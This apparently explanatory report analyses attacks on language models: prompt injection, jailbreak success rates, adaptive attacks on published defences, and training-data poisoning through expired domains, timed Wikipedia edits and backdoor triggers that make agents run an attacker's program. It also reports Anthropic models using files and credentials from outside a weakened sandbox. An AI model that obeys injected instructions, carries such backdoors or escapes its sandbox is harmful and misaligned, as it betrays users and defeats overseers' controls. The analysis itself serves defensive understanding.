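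The theft of a model's weights is a more lasting problem than most break-ins, because the owner cannot take back a copied file. The thief can run the model without the developer's filters, try any number of attacks in private, and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Anyone can do the same with a model whose developer has published the weights. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found these open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

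*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, as a way to take data out of Copilot without the user doing anything. Such an attack needs both a model that follows instructions in a stranger's text and software that lets the data leave. A maker can patch the software, but stopping the model from following those instructions is much harder.

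### Why SQL injection has a cure and prompt injection may not

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Suppose a website builds a database command around the name a visitor enters. If the visitor enters part of a command instead, the database may carry it out. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

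In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, technical director David C warned against taking the comparison between the two attacks too far. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to judge a CV, a candidate can hide a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and nothing inside the model reliably marks that sentence as data rather than an instruction.

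Developers can label untrusted text, try to detect attacks, or train a model to give priority to its proper instructions. In David C's view, these measures impose a distinction between instructions and untrusted text that the technology does not make, so the problem may never be completely fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

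The same difficulty affects jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Training a model against one attack makes that attack less likely to work, but attackers can reword it in endless ways, whereas adding a missing length check to a program stops every overlong text at that point. The argument's first premise, that the software contains flaws, is therefore easy to accept for models, and most of the dispute is about how quickly attackers can exploit those flaws.

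This comparison applies to language models as developers build them now. It doesn't rule out building a model that keeps instructions and data apart.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues tried to prove a limit of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). The usual summary of their theorem is that a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model has a nonzero chance of showing, but the proof needs somewhat stronger assumptions.

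Wolf and his colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. They assume that:

1. α is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare but has not removed it;
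2. the average score of P₋ is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt;
3. the two sources are different enough that each further sentence from P₋ is evidence for P₋ over P₊, by more than β on average on a logarithmic scale.

A model continues the text it receives in a similar manner, so a prompt made of sentences from P₋ gives P₋ more weight in what follows. The odds in favour of P₋ start at about α, and each sentence multiplies them by roughly e^β. They pass one after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. To bring the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, it is enough to use a prompt of

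(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found that ln(1/α) could plausibly lie between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If the values are 18 and 5, and ε is 0.01, five sentences are enough, even though P₋ starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Making P₋ another million times rarer would add only about three sentences.

The researchers could not separate a real model into its two sources, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its text to prompt the original model. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They tested attitudes, such as agreeableness, which are much simpler than helping someone plan an attack. A language model gives a tiny probability to almost any string of text, but that doesn't mean it contains a distinct source of such text,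 as the second and third assumptions require.

Limiting prompt length can remove the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't make the model safe, because the formula gives a sufficient length and a shorter prompt may also work. If five sentences are enough, a limit strict enough to help would also make the model useless for most purposes. A standing instruction from the developer to behave well forces the attacker to write more, but in the experiment it delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence. Generating 1,000 replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(1,000)/β sentences to the length given by the formula, or about 1.4 if β is 5.

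The theorem covers only the text the model produces, so it does not guarantee that an attack will succeed if a separate filter blocks the prompt or the reply. The attacker may still succeed if the filter is a model that he can also mislead. But a fixed rule that an agent cannot pay anyone more than $100 holds whatever the prompt contains, provided that the program enforcing it works.

Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. It gives no rate at which attackers will find one, so it cannot establish the argument's fourth premise.

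### Success rates after many attempts

Some developers measure how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests. If each attempt is independent and has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 99.4 percent after 100.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one of the fullest published curves, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All four models come from Anthropic. Because the tests differ, only the last two models in the table should be ranked against each other.

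| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within more attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | practically 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Attackers succeed on the easy ones within a few attempts, and further attempts mostly go to the hard ones. If attacks work 10 percent of the time on 45 percent of the tasks and 0.4 percent of the time on the rest, the average success rate for a single attempt is 4.7 percent, the same as for Opus 4.5. The attacker would succeed on 31 percent of the tasks within 10 attempts and 63 percent within 100, close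 to the measured figures.

In this made-up example, the attacker would succeed on 99 percent of the tasks within 1,000 attempts. If attacks on the harder tasks never worked, he would never get past 45 percent. A test that stops at 100 attempts cannot always distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one, so a curve that flattens may rise again later. A real attacker may also learn from his failures, which would make the curve steeper than one from a fixed set of attacks.

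An attacker doesn't always need many attempts on one person. If an instruction hidden on a web page works 0.2 percent of the time and agents read the page a million times, the attacker can expect about 2,000 successes. Each user faces only one attempt, and most come to no harm. Repeated attempts matter more to a company that an attacker has specifically targeted.

How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the rate of attacks succeeding within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is impressive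 but compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 percent.

### Differences between models

Attack success rates vary even more between models than between tasks. In the test that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker that Gray Swan has since launched. In the tracker's results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3 percent of the time.

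Success rates for a single attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who tries repeatedly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77 percent of the time. Cross gives a rate of 2.87 percent for hidden attacks on the later GPT-6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77 percent success rate would have a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts.

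These percentages don't measure how likely a business is to suffer a break-in, because that also depends on how often attackers try and whether the deceived agent has access to anything worth stealing.

### Competitions and professional testers

Public competitions expose models to more varied attacks than fixed tests do. In one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the model did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. About 3 percent of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

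Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the participants had divided their attempts equally, each model would have faced about 21,000 attacks, and about 100 would have succeeded against Opus 4.5. Somebody will almost certainly succeed against a model that the whole world can attack. At these rates, though, a given user of Opus 4.5 still has a good chance of never encountering a successful attack.

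The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's refusals across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But they have become harder to find, at least for some models and some kinds of request. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours according to Davies, who works at the institute. He also reports that attackers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

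The progress seems to come from deliberate work on safeguards, because a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Developers have worked hardest on the requests that worry them most, and models remain easier to misuse in other areas.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than about $14,000.

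The institute's experts did better against GPT-5.6. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, they found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced those attacks and took measures against them before the release, so the two groups may have tested different safeguards. The institute's testers may also be more skilled. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a later universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

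Developers replace their models every few months, so a jailbreak may stop working before many people have used it. But each new model also gives attackers a new system to search for weaknesses, much as new code adds flaws to an ordinary program. The institute's record suggests that each generation has taken longer to break than the last, but all have been broken.

### When a jailbreak counts as a compromise

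Successful attacks are harder to count for models than for servers because a developer's rules about harmful requests are less exact than a rule about who may read a file. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Another claim about the same model had much bigger consequences. According to CybersecAsia, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic temporarily shut Fable 5 down worldwide. The company restored it with a new filter that it said blocked this attack more than 99 percent of the time. AI Frontiers calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", so a flaw affecting only a small part of the model's behaviour may have been enough to close the whole service.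 The 99 percent figure covers one known attack and doesn't measure how well the filter would stop new ones.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

A defence can look strong when it is tested only against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches that repeatedly refined an attack based on its results, and held a competition with more than 500 participants.

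Most of the defences were reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
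| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against the defences in the first row, and a reported 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

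Lohn's formula for layered defences holds only if the layers fail independently. But Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could get past a model and its filters together, even when there were several filters. Language models trained on similar examples can share blind spots, so an extra filter may add much less protection than the formula suggests.

Nasr's team deliberately favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power, sometimes saw the detector's confidence score and never had an account closed. They were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost. A defence that made attacks a hundred times more expensive could still have failed this test, yet it would be valuable against criminals who need to make a profit. The researchers consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

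They also pointed out that training against attacks had given image-recognition models real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a step in this direction, a model that learns to attack other models so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses this exposes. OpenAI says its latest models had already reached top scores on commonly used tests. That makes the tests less useful, but it doesn't show that attackers can't devise new attacks.

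### Filters and what they cost

The best-documented success for a filter is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking them and fully succeeded only once. The institute later developed an automated attack that got through. Even so, thousands of hours for one success is a great improvement on ten minutes, and many attackers would give up long before that.

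Filters also stop people with legitimate purposes. Anthropic set the filters cautiously when it launched Fable 5. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that they took effect in under 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they took effect, a weaker model answered the user instead. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is a real attack and the filters take effect in 4 percent of sessions. At least 399 of every 400 interrupted sessions would then belong to people who meant no harm.

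The safeguards have since become less disruptive to users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. Fable still refuses to write exploits or help with most biology research, so penetration testers and biologists can't use it for some of their work. Organisations that need this help can apply for access to a less restricted version, though applying involves paperwork and delay.

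### Closing accounts

A provider can also watch for repeated failures and close the attacker's account. David C recommends logging enough to notice them, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack before it works. Tests that allow 15 or 100 attempts leave this defence out, and a simple model with made-up rates shows how much it could matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability b, the attacker's chance of succeeding before he loses the account is

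p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of getting the account closed, an attacker with one account succeeds about 4 percent of the time. With unlimited attempts, he would eventually succeed. If he can open 100 accounts, his chance rises to 98 percent, but raising the chance of closure to 50 percent per attempt lowers it to 33 percent. Closing accounts therefore works best when new ones are expensive or require proof of identity, though identity checks inconvenience honest customers.

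This defence does little against someone who hides instructions on a web page, since they may not have an account. It is also useless once an attacker has the weights on their own computer.

### Assuming the model will be deceived

The defences most likely to prove the argument wrong are designed on the assumption that some attacks will deceive the model, and they limit what a deceived model can do. DARPA's researchers similarly let the red team control the drone's camera but not its flight. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not forward the user's files.

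CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies a more elaborate version of this idea. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules. Microsoft has a related design called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says can "deterministically prevent" indirect prompt injection. If the rules cover an action, a cleverly worded email cannot make the program break them, no matter how many times an attacker tries.

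A strict design limits what the agent can do. For example, an assistant cannot follow whatever instructions it finds in a colleague's email, even if the user wants it to. The rules also have to be right. If they allow an agent to send invoices to any address in the user's contact list, an attacker who gets onto that list can receive them. Even if an attacker cannot get the files, he can still affect what the model writes and may cause it to produce a false summary.

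The program that enforces the rules is ordinary software, and its flaws may let an attack through. A capable model can look for them. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. These models were pursuing their assigned tasks, and no outsider had deceived them. The rate fell because the models behaved differently, so the drop gives little assurance about a model acting on an attacker's instructions.

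Still, containment helps the defender, because people can prove properties of a small program that checks every payment, just as seL4's developers proved properties of their kernel. Nobody knows how to do this for a model with billions of weights. With such a checker in place, the cumulative risk that a prompt injection succeeds may keep growing while the risk of a forbidden payment stays close to zero.

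### What developers concede

The companies that sell these models don't claim to have a complete solution. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to 1 percent but still called what remained a "meaningful risk", PYMNTS reports. Results have improved a good deal since OpenAI's admission, but Gray Swan's tracker still shows every leading model sometimes failing.

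David C compares the present with the years before 2010, when web developers put databases behind many sites before most of them had learned to prevent SQL injection. Better tools eventually made that attack rare. He fears that companies will add language models to their products just as carelessly, and he doesn't expect as complete a fix this time. He advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

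## Tampering with the data that AI models learn from

A prompt injection affects a model only while the attacker's text is in its input. Data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, can affect everyone who uses the model for as long as it stays in service. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Programs called crawlers copy much of this text from the web.

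The argument from attack surface and time also applies to training data, with some changes. Anyone can publish a web page, so strangers can plant material in a model's training data, and each new crawl of the web gives them another chance. If they succeed, the developer cannot fix the model by correcting a faulty line of code, because what it learned is spread over billions of weights. Further training may weaken the planted behaviour. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned material, but somebody has to find that material first.

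Attackers have a limited time to poison a model's pretraining data, because nothing published after the developer finishes collecting that data can change the model through pretraining. If each new model has an independent 1 percent chance of learning something an attacker planted, a developer who releases 20 models has an 18 percent chance of releasing at least one poisoned model. But the chance for any single model stays at 1 percent however long people use it.

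### Expired addresses and timed edits

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright. People training a model download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after somebody compiled the list. If a domain name's owner has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

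New lists have the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1 percent of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets they studied and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

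A second way to tamper with training data is to edit Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. The program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that such edits could get into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison.

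Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each picture's contents. If a picture has changed, its code no longer matches, and the downloading program can discard it. This stops the attack through expired domains but also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched, partly because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Hashes also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when somebody compiled the list. Three datasets published after the study's first version had no hashes.

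Carlini and colleagues recommended that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

### Why 250 documents were enough

The size of modern datasets once seemed to protect them, because an attacker who had to control a fixed share of the data would have more work to do as the dataset grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that include the weights).

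The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Here the trigger made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Text was visibly damaged once perplexity rose by 50, and by the end of training the trigger raised it by more than 200.

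The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The share of the largest model's data was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

which is about one token in 620,000. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of data, it was 0.0035 percent. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, and the attack worked about as well.

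If attackers had needed 0.1 percent of the data, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length in the largest dataset, and more in any bigger one. Because the number they need is constant, extra clean data does not dilute the attack. A bigger dataset also gives attackers more places to publish. Filtering still makes their work harder. If a filter removes 99 percent of poisoned documents, attackers must get 25,000 collected for 250 to remain.

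The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples to make it a useful assistant. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. An attacker would need another way to insert poisoned examples at this stage, perhaps by working as a contractor who writes them.

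Teaching a model to produce gibberish is very simple, and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the rest of a realistic training process. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

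### More harmful behaviour takes more poison

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a damaging behaviour, in which a trigger was meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

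When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded against the largest model on 92.7 percent of test requests. A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which implies an average success rate of at least 8 percent per attempt. The trigger was ordinary text that the intended victim's own requests might contain, so the attacker would not have to send the victim anything. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the attack succeeded on 10.5 percent of requests.

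In one training run with the rare trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents from about half a million to 2,500 lowered the attack's success rate from 20 to 1.4 percent. The larger set contained nearly 240 times as many tokens as the 250 documents that taught models to write gibberish.

This does not contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data and so could not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow. But it is a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to every kind of attack.

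Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned data harms a model's general ability to predict clean text, and found that this harm does depend on the poisoned share, growing roughly as a power of it. They did not measure backdoors. If both results hold for larger models, a fixed number of poisoned documents in an ever larger dataset would do less and less general damage while the backdoor still worked, and testers would be less likely to notice anything wrong.

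### How much poison gets through the filters

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it past a crawler and the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would get through. The researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters that developers had used for an open dataset.

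1. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments.
2. When a page had comments, the planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9 percent of the time.
3. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5 percent passed the filters for language, quality and signs of junk.

These figures multiply to 0.13 percent. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, although only about 6,500 of those would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

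But the comparison with the 250 documents makes the attack look too easy. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the earlier experiment. Nobody has shown that so little text would be enough. For the half a million documents in the stronger attack on agents, the same calculation gives nearly 400 million pages. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that the researchers could not see in a stored page, and other developers may filter differently.

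Some routes fail completely. Text in automatically placed advertisements never reached the dataset because the crawler's plain text left it out. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims, which read like ordinary prose.

### Whether later training removes it

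Before release, developers fine-tune a pretrained model and often train it further on which answers people prefer. They choose the data for these stages more carefully, so one might expect it to correct whatever the model picked up from the web.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters. When 0.1 percent of the data was poisoned, three survived both later stages of training: writing gibberish, revealing the text of a confidential prompt, and favouring a particular product or false claim. A backdoor meant to make the models answer harmful requests did not survive. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned.

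| Planted behaviour | Poisoned share | After later training | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.1% | Up to 100% of prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | 0.1% | Did not survive | Zhang and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program, ordinary trigger | 0.1% | 92.7% within 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program, rare trigger | 0.0005% | 1.4% within 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |
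| Preferring one company to its rival | 0.1% | Bias fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points | Graf and colleagues |

The studies from 2026 found conflicting effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found that their smallest model kept about 40 percent of its planted bias after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

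The kind of behaviour may explain the difference. Clean examples don't trigger a backdoor, so training on them has little to correct, whereas a general preference can show up in any conversation on the subject. The models also differed in size and design. The largest in Graf and colleagues' study had 1.3 billion parameters, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for models hundreds of times bigger.

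A dormant backdoor can still weaken with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had planted it.

### How well detection works

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. When the trigger was absent, the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned tried to run the attacker's program in at most 0.06 percent of tests. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model.

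A tester who doesn't know the trigger can let the model write freely and hope it repeats some of the poisoned text it memorised. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) works this way.

The method depends on the model repeating something useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor.

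In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched model weights for a backdoor's trigger phrase without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the real trigger phrase. An attacker who trained a model specifically to defeat the method could push the trigger out of first place, though traces remained in individual parts of the weights.

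That evasion requires control over the training. Somebody who uploads a finished model for others to download has that control, but somebody who can only publish web pages doesn't. The method also concerns backdoors added in fine-tuning, and may work less well on those added in pretraining.

Defenders can also limit the damage without finding the trigger. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work against data poisoning much as they do against prompt injection, because a backdoored agent still has to issue the harmful command, whatever triggered it. They don't help when a model gives bad advice, since there is no command to check.

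### False medical claims

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8 percent. The poisoned model did as well as a clean one on standard medical tests, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

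This attack needs no trigger, and the attacker never has to reach the patient. But the effect was modest, and the test did not measure how many people would act on the advice. In the same study, comparing the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. This method works best for claims that can be checked against settled knowledge.

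### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool artists can use to poison training data. It alters their pictures so that image models trained on them without permission learn the wrong things. Many artists downloaded it, but nobody has shown publicly that it damaged a commercial model.

To find out whether attackers were already exploiting expired domains, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, whose new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found no malicious case in the part of LAION-400M that they checked.

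The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the network published millions of articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the group suggested that the articles might be intended for AI crawlers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33 percent of their answers. Some of the questions were neutral, but others assumed the false story was true or asked for help spreading it.

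Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) concluded in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that gaps in the available information explained chatbots' references to Pravda sites better than successful manipulation did. In their own test of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references appeared mostly when few reliable sources had covered the subject.

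The two percentages come from different questions and different chatbots, so they don't measure the same thing. Neither test shows that the network changed what a model learned, because chatbots can search the web while answering, and one that links to a Pravda article may have found it that way. To demonstrate poisoning, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the articles.

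### Malicious files in public repositories

There is firm evidence of another kind of attack, which puts harmful instructions in the model file itself. Developers share models through public repositories such as Hugging Face, and many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful instructions, although security researchers may have uploaded some of them.

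A file like this compromises the computer that opens it, even if the model inside learned from clean data. This makes it an ordinary software attack, and ordinary software defenses work against it. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without executable code, and Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware.

The fix does not protect against a model whose weights somebody has deliberately altered. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed this by editing an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon, then uploading it under a name almost identical to the original maker's. The file did not harm the computer that loaded it. Developers can reduce this risk by checking who published a model and comparing its hash with the maker's. But a hash is only as trustworthy as the place that publishes it, and attackers can break into a repository, as OpenAI's test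 agents did at Hugging Face.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a frontier model

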